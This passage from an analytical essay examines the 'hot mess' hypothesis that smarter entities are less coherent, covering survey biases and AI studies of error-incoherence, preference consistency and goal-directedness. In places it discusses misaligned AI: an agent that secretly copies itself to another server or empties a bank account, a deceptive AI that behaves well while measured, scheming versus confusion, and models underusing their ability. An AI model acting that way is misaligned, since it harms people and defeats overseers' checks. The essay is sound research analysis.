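Thinking of a company as a person might also make it seem more unified. David Hamilton and Steven Sherman argued in *Perceiving Persons and Groups* (1996) that people expect an individual's personality to form a coherent whole but expect less unity from a group. When a friend who is always generous refuses to lend someone ten dollars, people look for a reason that fits with what else they know about her, but when one member of a generous club refuses, they can just conclude that the members differ.

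This suggests that raters should put organizations below individual people for coherence. But in his remarks about the survey, Sohl-Dickstein tried to explain why an organization might be more coherent than its members. The raters may have thought of companies as single agents with a purpose, or they may have known that budgets and managers keep companies on course. Hamilton and Sherman were also writing about how people form impressions from information about a person or a group, which is a different task from ranking entities such as Congress and an ant.

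If people expect groups to lack unity, they could rate all organizations as less coherent, but that expectation alone could not make coherence ratings fall as intelligence rises among organizations. For that, raters would have to see less unity in the more intelligent organizations. They might if they thought larger organizations were more intelligent, because a small charity with one cause seems more like a single agent than a government with dozens of departments. But a government's departments may actually pursue conflicting goals, in which case a low coherence rating would be accurate.

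### Predicting language models

Language models allow a more direct test of whether people find more capable systems harder to predict. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan ran one in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* in 2024, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how seeing a model answer one question changed people's expectations about another. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not always match those generalizations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

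For example, suppose a weak model can answer 40 out of 100 questions. It fails so often that people trust it with only 20, and it gets all 20 right. A stronger model can answer 80. It does so well on hard questions that people trust it with 95, so it gets at least 15 of those wrong. The stronger model can answer twice as many questions, but people have a worse idea of which ones it will get wrong.

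This evidence shows that an observer's errors can grow with a system's ability, as the modeling explanation requires. However, it concerns right and wrong answers rather than goals, and people who misjudge where a model will fail may not think it is incoherent. The pattern also may not continue as models improve. If a model answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly, someone who always expects a correct answer will be wrong only once.

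## What else could make the two sets of ratings run in opposite directions?

Besides modeling difficulty, the two rankings could run in opposite directions because of how the list-makers chose the entities, what the raters knew or believed about them, or the task of ranking 60 very different things. The raters could also have been right that smarter entities undermine themselves more.

### Fame as a filter

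One reader of the survey argued that the trend among organizations comes from how they were selected. People can only list organizations they have heard of, and both intelligence and coherence help an organization become famous. A famous organization of ordinary intelligence is therefore probably unusually coherent, while a brilliant one can be famous even if it is disorganized. As a result, the smarter organizations among the famous ones will tend to be less coherent, even if the two traits are unrelated among organizations in general.

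Joseph Berkson described this kind of selection effect in 1946, using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must have had some other reason to come to the hospital, so hospital records can make diabetes seem to protect against gallbladder disease.

The effect can be large. Suppose an organization's intelligence *X* and coherence *Y* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the list contains only the top 10 percent of organizations by *X* + *Y*. Among all organizations, the sum *S* = *X* + *Y* and the difference *D* = *X* − *Y* each have a variance of 2. They are also independent, so selecting by *S* does not change the variance of *D*.

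Selection does shrink the variance of *S*. If *c* is the cutoff for a standard normal variable and λ is the variable's average above that cutoff, its variance above the cutoff is 1 + *c*λ − λ². For the top 10 percent, *c* is 1.2816 and λ is 1.7550, which gives 0.169. The variance of *S* therefore falls from 2 to 0.338. Since *X* = (*S* + *D*) / 2 and *Y* = (*S* − *D*) / 2,

cov(*X*, *Y*) = (0.338 − 2) / 4 = −0.415

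var(*X*) = var(*Y*) = (0.338 + 2) / 4 = 0.585

correlation = −0.415 / 0.585 = −0.71

To make the list, an organization's intelligence and coherence must total at least 1.81. Organizations of average intelligence (*X* = 0) therefore need a coherence of at least 1.81, and those that make the list have an average coherence of 2.2. Organizations with an intelligence of 2 need a coherence of only −0.19, and those that make the list average 0.7.

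Selection can reverse a positive relationship. If the correlation between intelligence and coherence were +0.5 among all organizations, it would be −0.33 among the top 10 percent.

But these figures assume that only intelligence and coherence make an organization famous. Size, age and luck matter too. If they account for half the variation in fame, the correlation between two independent traits falls from −0.71 to −0.26. Some organizations are also famous because they are incoherent, since newspapers often cover quarrels. If fame depended on intelligence minus coherence, the same calculation would give +0.71, and the smarter organizations on the list would tend to be more coherent. So fame could explain part of the trend among organizations, but it probably couldn't produce a strong trend by itself.

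Fame explains much less about organisms. People know oaks because they are common and large, not because they seem intelligent or steady. Sohl-Dickstein asked for "diverse" organisms but "well known" models and people. He didn't ask for famous institutions, although people listing institutions from memory will mostly name famous ones. If fame were the main cause of the trend, the trend should therefore be clear among the people on the list, but it seems weak there. This may be because people become famous for talents, looks or inherited money more often than for pursuing their goals consistently.

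Survival could filter organizations in a similar way. A company that is neither clever nor coherent may go bankrupt before anyone can list it. The negative correlation would then hold among all surviving companies, not just the famous ones. Sohl-Dickstein thought it would be interesting to see whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent at the same level of intelligence. If they are, that would support the idea that coherence helps organizations survive.

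If the correlation came from fame or survival, it would be a poor guide to future AI, because it wouldn't mean that gaining intelligence makes an entity less coherent. A famous, steady company that hired a hundred brilliant engineers might become smarter and stay just as steady.

### Hearing about more failures

Raters know about many of the US Congress's failures and almost none of an oak's. An oak may open its leaves during a warm spell and lose them to frost the next week, but no newspaper reports it. Suppose Congress and the oak each act against their own goals 100 times in ten years, and a rater has heard about 40 of Congress's failures and none of the oak's. If the rater goes by the failures that come to mind, they will rate the oak as far more coherent than Congress.

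This kind of familiarity has the opposite effect to modeling difficulty, because knowing more about an entity lowers its coherence rating. For example, ants find food by following scent trails, and a misplaced trail can make an ant walk in circles. A rater who learns this will probably rate ants as less coherent.

Familiarity could produce the survey's trend only if the raters knew more about the smarter entities. They probably did for living creatures, since they live among humans and rarely see sea anemones. The same may be true of organizations, because a national government gets more press coverage than a small charity.

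Familiarity could easily explain why the raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence, since many of the raters did research on such models and had presumably seen them fail. But it doesn't so easily explain the trend among the models, because a researcher may know the failures of a small image classifier as well as those of a more capable system.

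In related research, psychologists have found that members of a group tend to see it as more varied than other groups. An engineering student, for example, might think that engineers differ a lot from one another but that business students are all much the same. Judd (1995), summarizing 1992 work by Park and colleagues on engineering and business students, writes that the effect appears to come from how people divide a group into subgroups, and not from greater familiarity with their own group. The engineering student may think of engineers as bridge builders, chip designers and programmers, but have no such divisions in mind for business students.

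This is some evidence against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation. Hearing more about Congress may not be enough to make it look less coherent, but thinking of it as two parties in two chambers might be, and raters who follow politics probably think of it that way. However, the research is about how much the members of a group differ, while the survey asked whether an entity's actions fit together. Those questions are similar for a legislature, but not for a single animal such as a crow.

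More knowledge could also lower a rating at first and raise it later. A newspaper reader learns that a senator's bill has failed for the third time and concludes that the senator is wasting her time. A member of her staff knows that the senator expected the bill to fail and wanted her opponents to vote against it before an election. The reader knows more than someone who has never heard of the senator, but not enough to see that she is acting consistently.

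### Single-minded ants and troubled geniuses

Raters could have relied on stereotypes about an entity even if they knew nothing about its failures. In stories, for example, ants are hardworking and geniuses are tormented. If most scientists believe that simple creatures want one thing and clever ones are torn between many, the coherence raters could have ranked a sea anemone near the top on that basis alone. Using separate groups of raters doesn't rule this out, because the groups could share the same belief.

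People can come to believe that two traits are related when they are not, which psychologists call an illusory correlation. One cause is that unusual cases attract attention. A brilliant mathematician who forgot where he lived is more memorable than one who always paid her rent on time. People who expect two traits to go together also tend to overestimate how often they have seen them together.

A belief like this could affect all three categories, but it doesn't seem to fit with how widely the coherence raters disagreed. The raters agreed about intelligence, so if the coherence raters had just reversed their own idea of how intelligent everything is, they should have agreed about equally well on coherence.

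This shows that no such belief determined the coherence rankings, but a weak influence would have been enough to make the two sets of ratings run in opposite directions. Suppose that any two coherence rankings have a correlation of 0.2, entirely because the raters share a belief that clever entities are conflicted. Each rater's ranking then has a correlation of −√0.2, or about −0.45, with the entities' perceived intelligence. Averaging the six rankings mostly cancels out the raters' individual opinions, so the average has a correlation of about −0.77 with perceived intelligence. A belief that explains only a fifth of the variation in each rater's ranking can therefore explain 60 percent of the variation in the average.

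This common belief could also be true. The psychologist Keith Stanovich defended a scholarly version of it in 2013. He argued that models of perfectly rational choice describe simple animals better than they describe humans, and that the complexity of human minds makes people partly irrational. The philosopher Zilhão discusses this argument in *Cognition and Rationality*.

One finding behind this view comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who only wants as much as possible should accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low offers because they consider them unfair. When Jensen, Call and Tomasello adapted the game for chimpanzees in 2007, those making offers were almost always selfish, and those receiving them accepted almost any offer above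 zero.

But refusing a low offer can be consistent. Suppose someone is offered 2 dollars out of 10, and being treated unfairly bothers them as much as losing 3 dollars. Accepting is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to them and refusing is worth 0, so they refuse. If they refuse every such offer for the same reason, they have one more goal than the chimpanzee, being treated fairly, but they pursue their goals just as consistently.

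Zilhão thinks people in the debate confuse three meanings of "rational", which he takes from the biologist Alex Kacelnik. The word can mean having beliefs and desires that fit together, behaving consistently as if to maximize expected utility, or maximizing biological fitness. He concludes that Stanovich's view is untenable once these meanings are kept apart. Goal-consistency is closest to the second meaning, and an animal could have high biological fitness without it. A rater who admires how well sea anemones survive might mistake that success for coherence.

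### More ways to go wrong

If the hot mess hypothesis is true, the simplest explanation of the ratings is that they are accurate. The most plausible reason for it to be true is that smarter agents can do more things, and so have more ways to undermine their own goals. As one reader of the survey pointed out, an amoeba can't show much incoherence because it can do so little. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish they didn't want one, but this conflict requires desires about one's own desires, which an amoeba presumably lacks.

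Suppose any two of an agent's projects have a 2 percent chance of conflicting. An agent with 3 projects has 3 pairs and can expect 0.06 conflicts, or 0.02 per project. An agent with 20 projects has 190 pairs and can expect 3.8 conflicts, or 0.19 per project.

Intelligence could also help the agent avoid these conflicts, for example by planning ahead. To get back to 0.02 conflicts per project, the agent with 20 projects would have to reduce the chance that any two projects conflict from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. Smarter agents would therefore be less coherent if their options grew faster than their ability to coordinate them, but we can't determine whether that happens just by counting the options.

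Hägele and colleagues make a similar argument about AI models. A language model moves through a space of possible states as it writes text or takes actions, and almost none of the ways of moving through that space optimize one fixed objective. The space grows as a model gains abilities, and they expect it to become harder to make the model act as an optimizer. They add that random errors usually build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and that actions in the real world often can't be undone. They present these as reasons to expect the effect and did not test them.

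The argument about the space of states applies only to perfect optimizers, which weakens it. A dart thrown at random at a square has no chance of landing exactly on a given line, but it has some chance of landing close to it. An AI that comes close to optimizing a goal could be just as dangerous as one that optimizes it perfectly. Developers also don't pick systems at random. Another reader of the survey argued that developers train AI systems to be competent, which takes both intelligence and coherence, and that incoherent systems will struggle to compete in the marketplace.

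Raters may have judged more intelligent entities less coherent because those entities can do more, which gives them more ways to undermine themselves. This would fit the trends in all three categories, since crows have more options than sea anemones, governments have more than small charities, and language models have more uses than image classifiers. It would also fit the weak trend among people, who differ less in what they can do than species do. But it fits the differences between the categories badly. An image classifier can do far less than most animals, so it should have fewer ways to undermine itself, yet the raters judged models to be much less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

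The raters may also have judged the same failure differently depending on whether the entity could have prevented it. A person who leaves a window open while the heater is running seems to be working against themselves. A thermostat in the same room wastes just as much heat, but nobody expects it to close the window. Raters who think this way will rate smarter entities as less coherent even when those entities waste no more than simple ones.

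### Sixty unlike things in one list

People who have to compare an oak with a government may fall back on a simple rule, as one rater did by ranking every organization above every person in intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that an entity's rank depends on what else is on the list, which makes the ranks hard to interpret. People who sort things into categories also tend to exaggerate differences between the categories and play down differences within them, a habit the psychologist Henri Tajfel identified in the late 1950s.

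A rule that raises or lowers the ratings of an entire category equally cannot explain a trend within that category. But the category of living creatures includes both people and other organisms, so a rule that applies only to people could create a trend within it.

Suppose this category contains 15 people and 15 other organisms. The intelligence raters rank all the people above all the other organisms, and the coherence raters rank all the people below them, because they think of humans as a mess. Within each of these two groups, both sets of raters choose the order at random. The people then have intelligence ranks from 16 to 30, with an average of 23, and coherence ranks from 1 to 15, with an average of 8. The other organisms average 8 for intelligence and 23 for coherence.

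Each average is 7.5 places from the middle of the list, so the covariance between the two rankings is about −7.5², or −56.25. The variance of the numbers from 1 to 30 is 74.9, so the rank correlation is about −56.25 / 74.9 = −0.75, even though there is no trend among the people or among the other organisms.

This would explain why the trend among living creatures seems to disappear among the people alone. Raters could have followed similar rules in the other categories, such as putting every government above every company for intelligence and below it for coherence, or doing the same with language models and image classifiers. Anyone with the published rankings can test the explanation for living creatures by removing the people. If organisms rated smarter still rank lower for coherence, a rule about people cannot be the whole explanation.

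### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and different ones may matter most in different categories. For example, fame might explain part of the trend among organizations, while a rule about people might explain much of the trend among living creatures. Modeling difficulty, shared beliefs and range of action are simpler in one respect, because any one of them could produce all three trends.

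Changing the survey could help distinguish between these explanations. One change is to teach the raters more about one entity at a time. Teaching them about all 60 at once wouldn't separate modeling difficulty, which predicts that the clever entities would rise, from familiarity, which predicts that the simple ones would fall. These results look the same in a ranking, because some entities can only rise if others fall. The survey could also use entities drawn at random from a complete register of companies or species, or have raters rank a single category without seeing the others.

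| Explanation | Raters learn more about one clever entity | Entities come from a random draw | Raters rank only one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling difficulty | Its coherence rating rises | Trend remains | Trend remains, but is weaker if the members are about equally hard to model |
| Selection by fame | No consistent change | Trend shrinks or disappears | Trend remains if the members are still famous |
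| Familiarity | Its coherence rating falls | Trend shrinks, because raters know little about most of the entities | Trend remains if raters know the smarter members better |
| Shared beliefs | Its coherence rating rises if the belief is false | Trend remains | Trend remains |
| Range of action | No consistent change, because the rating was already accurate | Trend remains | Trend remains if smarter members have more options |
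| Forced comparison | Little change, unless raters give up their rule | Trend remains | Trend shrinks or disappears, provided that people and other organisms are in separate lists |

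## Do measurements without human raters show the same pattern?

Measurements of AI models show only part of the survey's pattern. When language models reason for longer, their errors vary more from one attempt to the next. But larger models are not always less consistent than smaller ones, and the larger models' stated preferences are more consistent. Most of the evidence about errors comes from the 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues, who tested the hot mess hypothesis on AI systems.

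### Bias and variance in a multiple-choice test

Researchers can give a model the same question many times and compare its answers with the right one. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance rather than bias:

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model picks A in 27 of 30 attempts and B in the other three, so its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance between this average and the right answer, which is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02.

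The variance is the average squared distance between the individual attempts and the average answer. That distance is 0.02 for each attempt that picks A and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for each attempt that picks B. The variance is therefore (27 × 0.02 + 3 × 1.62) / 30 = 0.18, and the error-incoherence is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. Two other invented models get very different results:

| Answers in 30 attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
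|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A 6 times, B, C and D 8 times each | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| B 30 times | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The model that is nearly always right has the highest error-incoherence, and the one that answers almost at random has about half as much. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it does not measure how many errors the model makes. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals the fraction of attempts it gets right. With *p* for that fraction, the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is 2(1 − *p*), so the ratio is *p*. Over a whole test, greater accuracy does not necessarily raise error-incoherence, because a model that always gets some questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of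 the others has an error-incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version that uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. They found the same overall patterns with both.

### Longer reasoning

The models they tested were current in the summer of 2025 and included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and questions from many academic subjects (MMLU), repaired real software (SWE-Bench), and answered questions about their own attitudes to things like being switched off. Every question or task had at least 30 samples. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts for each, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt.

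Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions for every model on every task. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought this was trivially true, because harder tasks take longer and lead to more mistakes. But a hard question doesn't always make a model's answers vary, since a trick question might lead it to the same wrong answer every time. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, where difficulty can't explain the differences. They split the attempts at the median amount of reasoning. On the science questions, the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but only slightly different accuracy.

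Longer reasoning may not cause the scatter. A model that gets confused early may both reason for longer and give widely varying answers. When the researchers used a setting that lets models reason more, error-incoherence on the science questions fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning is partly a result of confusion.

Averaging several attempts also made the errors more systematic. An average of *n* independent attempts has 1/*n* of the variance and the same bias. If the first model in the table averaged nine attempts, its variance would drop from 0.18 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls this way, but they note that an agent often can't retry an action in the real world because it can't undo the first attempt.

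### Larger models

The survey's trend concerns intelligence, so the results for model size matter more here. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones.

Larger models made fewer errors in both cases, but on hard questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias. For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20, while a large one has 0.10 for each. The large model's error is a third of the small model's, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 instead of 0.33.

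Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, although Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with model size on the hardest MMLU questions. RobertM thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise and pointed out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

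Error-incoherence increased most clearly with size in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by moving downhill in short steps. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

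However, this variance comes from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem. The networks always chose the most probable next digit, so each would take the same path every time it began from the same point. RobertM also objected that the small networks miss the lowest point because they lack the ability to reach it, and that this is little evidence about an AI with the wrong goal. David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, replied that bias falling faster than variance is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, though he was unsure how good a test this was.

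### How the paper uses the survey

Hägele and colleagues place the survey's reversed coherence ranks between the results for Qwen3 and the artificial task. They present the survey as another case of error-incoherence rising with intelligence, although its raters did not judge repeated attempts at a task.

An entity can do well on error-incoherence and badly on human ratings of coherence, or the reverse. Suppose an assistant books every meeting its owner asks for, then always cancels it an hour later. Its error-incoherence is 0 because it fails the same way every time, but a rater asked about self-undermining behavior should put it near the bottom for coherence. Another assistant books meetings correctly but picks the wrong room about one time in twenty. Nearly all of its error could be variance, yet a rater would probably consider it very coherent.

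"Incoherence" rises with intelligence in both the survey and some of the experiments, but this doesn't validate either measure. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age, yet shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. Two measures can also both rise with intelligence without rising with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with intelligence, the correlation between them can be anything from 0.6² − (1 − 0.6²) = −0.28 up to 1.

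A better test would apply both measures to the same entities and compare the resulting rankings. This isn't possible with the paper's data, because the raters sorted their lists in 2023, before any of the language models in its experiments existed.

Hägele and colleagues wrote in their abstract for the machine learning conference ICLR that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In a later version of the paper, they wrote instead that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they renamed the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". The new name describes the experiments better but fits the survey worse, because "incoherence" is at least roughly what the raters judged.

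### Criticism of the name, and the reply

The change of name followed criticism on LessWrong. RobertM mainly objected that the paper defines incoherence in a narrow technical sense but relies on the everyday sense when it draws conclusions about AI risk. Another participant compared this to a habit that the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* described, in which researchers build something new, name it after a familiar feature of human minds, and then announce discoveries about that feature.

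To show how the two senses differ, RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but it rarely fails, so it could be very good at pursuing a goal that harms people.

The authors answered in two comments. In the first, they agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also wrote that they had not studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt, and that some of their text had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. In the second, they apologized for sloppy parts of the summary, which they had since revised, but defended the paper. They wrote that they would much prefer RobertM's imaginary model to one whose errors were mostly bias, because any goal that RobertM's model pursued without being trained to would differ between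 copies of the model and change over time.

This reply assumes that variation between attempts goes along with confusion within each attempt. Suppose an agent runs 30 times and goes wrong in a different way each time, but carries out each plan competently from start to finish. It might secretly copy itself to another server in one run and empty a bank account in the next. The variance would be high, but no single run would be a mess. The authors cite their finding that error-incoherence rises with the number of actions as evidence of inconsistency over time. But that finding also compares the outcomes of separate attempts, so it doesn't show that a model changes its goal partway through one.

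Johnston thought an agent like this would be unstable. If it has so little information about its goal that it picks a new one in every run, it may also lose track of the goal from one day to the next, and then it will flail. His broader defense was that a common theory of misalignment predicts mostly bias. On that theory, an AI becomes generally capable before training has fixed its goals, so it should fail by competently doing the wrong thing. If capable models instead fail in scattered ways, the theory becomes less likely. Still, he suggested that a fair summary would call the paper "extremely weak evidence" that very capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

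RobertM also argued that a deceptive AI could look friendly and incoherent while anyone was measuring it. The authors replied that such an AI would consistently cause an outcome people did not want, which counts as bias. That is true of what the AI eventually does, but they can only measure bias on the tests they give it, and it may behave well on those.

The authors also used the survey to defend their results about intelligence. RobertM had written that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size. The authors answered that two of the three "experimental settings" they had plotted together show a robust increase in error-incoherence with intelligence. One of those two is the survey. The other two settings show a clear increase in an artificial task with tiny networks and a mixed result with language models.

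Two other posts on LessWrong criticize the paper on different grounds. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments would not settle the paper's conclusion even if its definition of incoherence were right. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

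### More consistent preferences

A different measure of coherence shows the opposite trend from the survey's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences are consistent with one another in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer.

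One test looked for circular preferences like those of Grace's fruit-lover. A model that chose at random between each pair in a set of three options would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of choice are circular. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets contained a cycle.

The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicted that the model would prefer *x* to *y* with probability

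P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the other event has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

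This is close to the survey's utility question, and the more capable systems did better on it. But most of the evidence concerns models' stated preferences, and a model could rank 500 events perfectly consistently and still lose track of its goal during a long programming task. The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent between the two events rather than inconsistent.

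One of Mazeika and colleagues' results even points toward greater inconsistency in larger models. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic curve better than smaller models' did. Someone whose choices follow such a curve might value an amount *A* after *t* months at *A* / (1 + *t*). They would take $1,000 today over $1,500 in a month, since the later sum is worth only $750 to them. But if the same sums were 12 and 13 months away, they would choose to wait for the $1,500, because 1,500 / 14 is about 107 and 1,000 / 13 is about 77. A year later, they would change their minds and take the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues always made one of the two sums available immediately, so they did not observe such reversals, but a model that applied the same curve every month would make them.

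### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something closer to the fraction in Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, the part of its capability that an entity applies coherently. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

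In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test how well it can measure by asking only for the height of a block. Suppose random choices give towers that average 15 centimeters, and the model would average 17 if it measured as well as it can. If its towers actually average 16.4, its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.7. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

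Most of the eight models did not use their full ability. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But goal-directedness was not strongly related to ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a given arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. These results don't support the claim that coherence rises with intelligence or the claim that it falls, though they come from only eight models stacking up to five blocks.

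### The researcher's choice of target

These measures don't depend on people's impressions of how coherent a model is, but researchers still decide what counts as success. Suppose a machine has learned to cut boards to 100 centimeters because of a typing error in an order for 103. Its boards average exactly 100 centimeters, with a variance of 1. Measured against the length the machine learned, the boards have a squared bias of 0 and an error-incoherence of 1. Measured against the length the customer wanted, the same boards have a squared bias of 9 and an error-incoherence of 1 / 10 = 0.1.

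Hägele and colleagues discuss this kind of error, in which the training objective differs from what people intended. They believe it played no meaningful part in their tasks, but worry that where it does occur, it will dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. They also acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to open-ended or hidden goals because it needs a well-defined target.

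Sometimes variation is the right behavior. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to choose moves at random. A perfect player would score as highly incoherent on a measure that treated one move as correct. The same commenter uses language models for creative writing and considers a lack of variety a serious fault.

The other studies depend on similar choices. Mazeika and colleagues chose the 500 events, and a model might have less consistent preferences about events they left out. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals well.

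Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a researcher's formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They give the example of a mouse moving toward cheese in a maze. It may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each description of its goal could give a different score. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy for getting it, so a simple comparison with the best strategy can't show whether the mouse wants cheese. They accept that such measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

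Those assumptions are much easier to see in the experiments than in the survey. Anyone can read which goal Everitt and colleagues gave a model, change it and run the test again. But when two survey raters disagreed about Congress, nobody could tell whether they had different goals in mind.

Researchers can also try to judge an agent by its own understanding of its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the open model GPT-OSS-20B found its way to a marked square in a series of grids. The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of its runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward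 the key.

They then trained small networks to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct where it placed itself and the goal. The map was approximate, but the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. An agent that places the goal two squares too far to the left and walks there ends up in the wrong place, but it is pursuing the goal consistently, like Omar with his traffic app. This method distinguishes false beliefs from inconsistent pursuit better than comparing the agent's route with the best one.

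However, the researchers had told the model where to go, so they did not need to discover its goal. Discovering a goal may be much harder. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance.

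## What study could separate how coherent an entity looks from how coherent it is?

To separate how coherent an entity looks from how coherent it is, researchers would have to measure how consistently it pursues its goals without relying on anyone's impression, or set that consistency themselves. Sohl-Dickstein ended his post by suggesting improvements to the survey and ways to replace the ratings with objective measures. These suggestions would partly meet that requirement.

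### Better ratings

The coherence question was complicated and imprecise, which Sohl-Dickstein calls a bad combination. He suggests defining coherence more precisely and giving different raters different wordings. Even if everyone understood one wording the same way, researchers would still need others to learn how the trend changes with the wording. One group could answer only the utility question and another only the self-undermining question. If smarter entities ranked lower on the first but not on the second, the 2023 trend would probably reflect how long a description each entity needs.

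He also wants more raters, which would shrink the error bars, and more entities from more people. Choosing the entities more systematically would reduce selection by fame. He would also ask about other attributes, including how much damage an entity can do. Ratings of damage would bear directly on gwern's objection that an incoherent agent can still be dangerous.

Another suggestion is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on noise, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent chance of finding at least one. The survey's data could be analyzed in more than one way, for example with humans separate from other living creatures or grouped with them.

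The largest change would be to stop asking people to sort a list. Raters would instead compare two entities at a time, answering questions like "Is an ostrich or an ant smarter?" Researchers could then give each entity an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. If two entities have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected share of raters who choose the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁) / 400)).

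Suppose the ostrich has an intelligence score of 1600 and the ant 1400. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so about 76 percent of raters should choose the ostrich. Each answer adjusts the scores. If the largest possible adjustment is 32 points and the next rater chooses the ant, the ostrich loses 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the ant gains as many. If the rater chooses the ostrich, it gains only about 8 points and the ant loses as many, because that answer was more likely.

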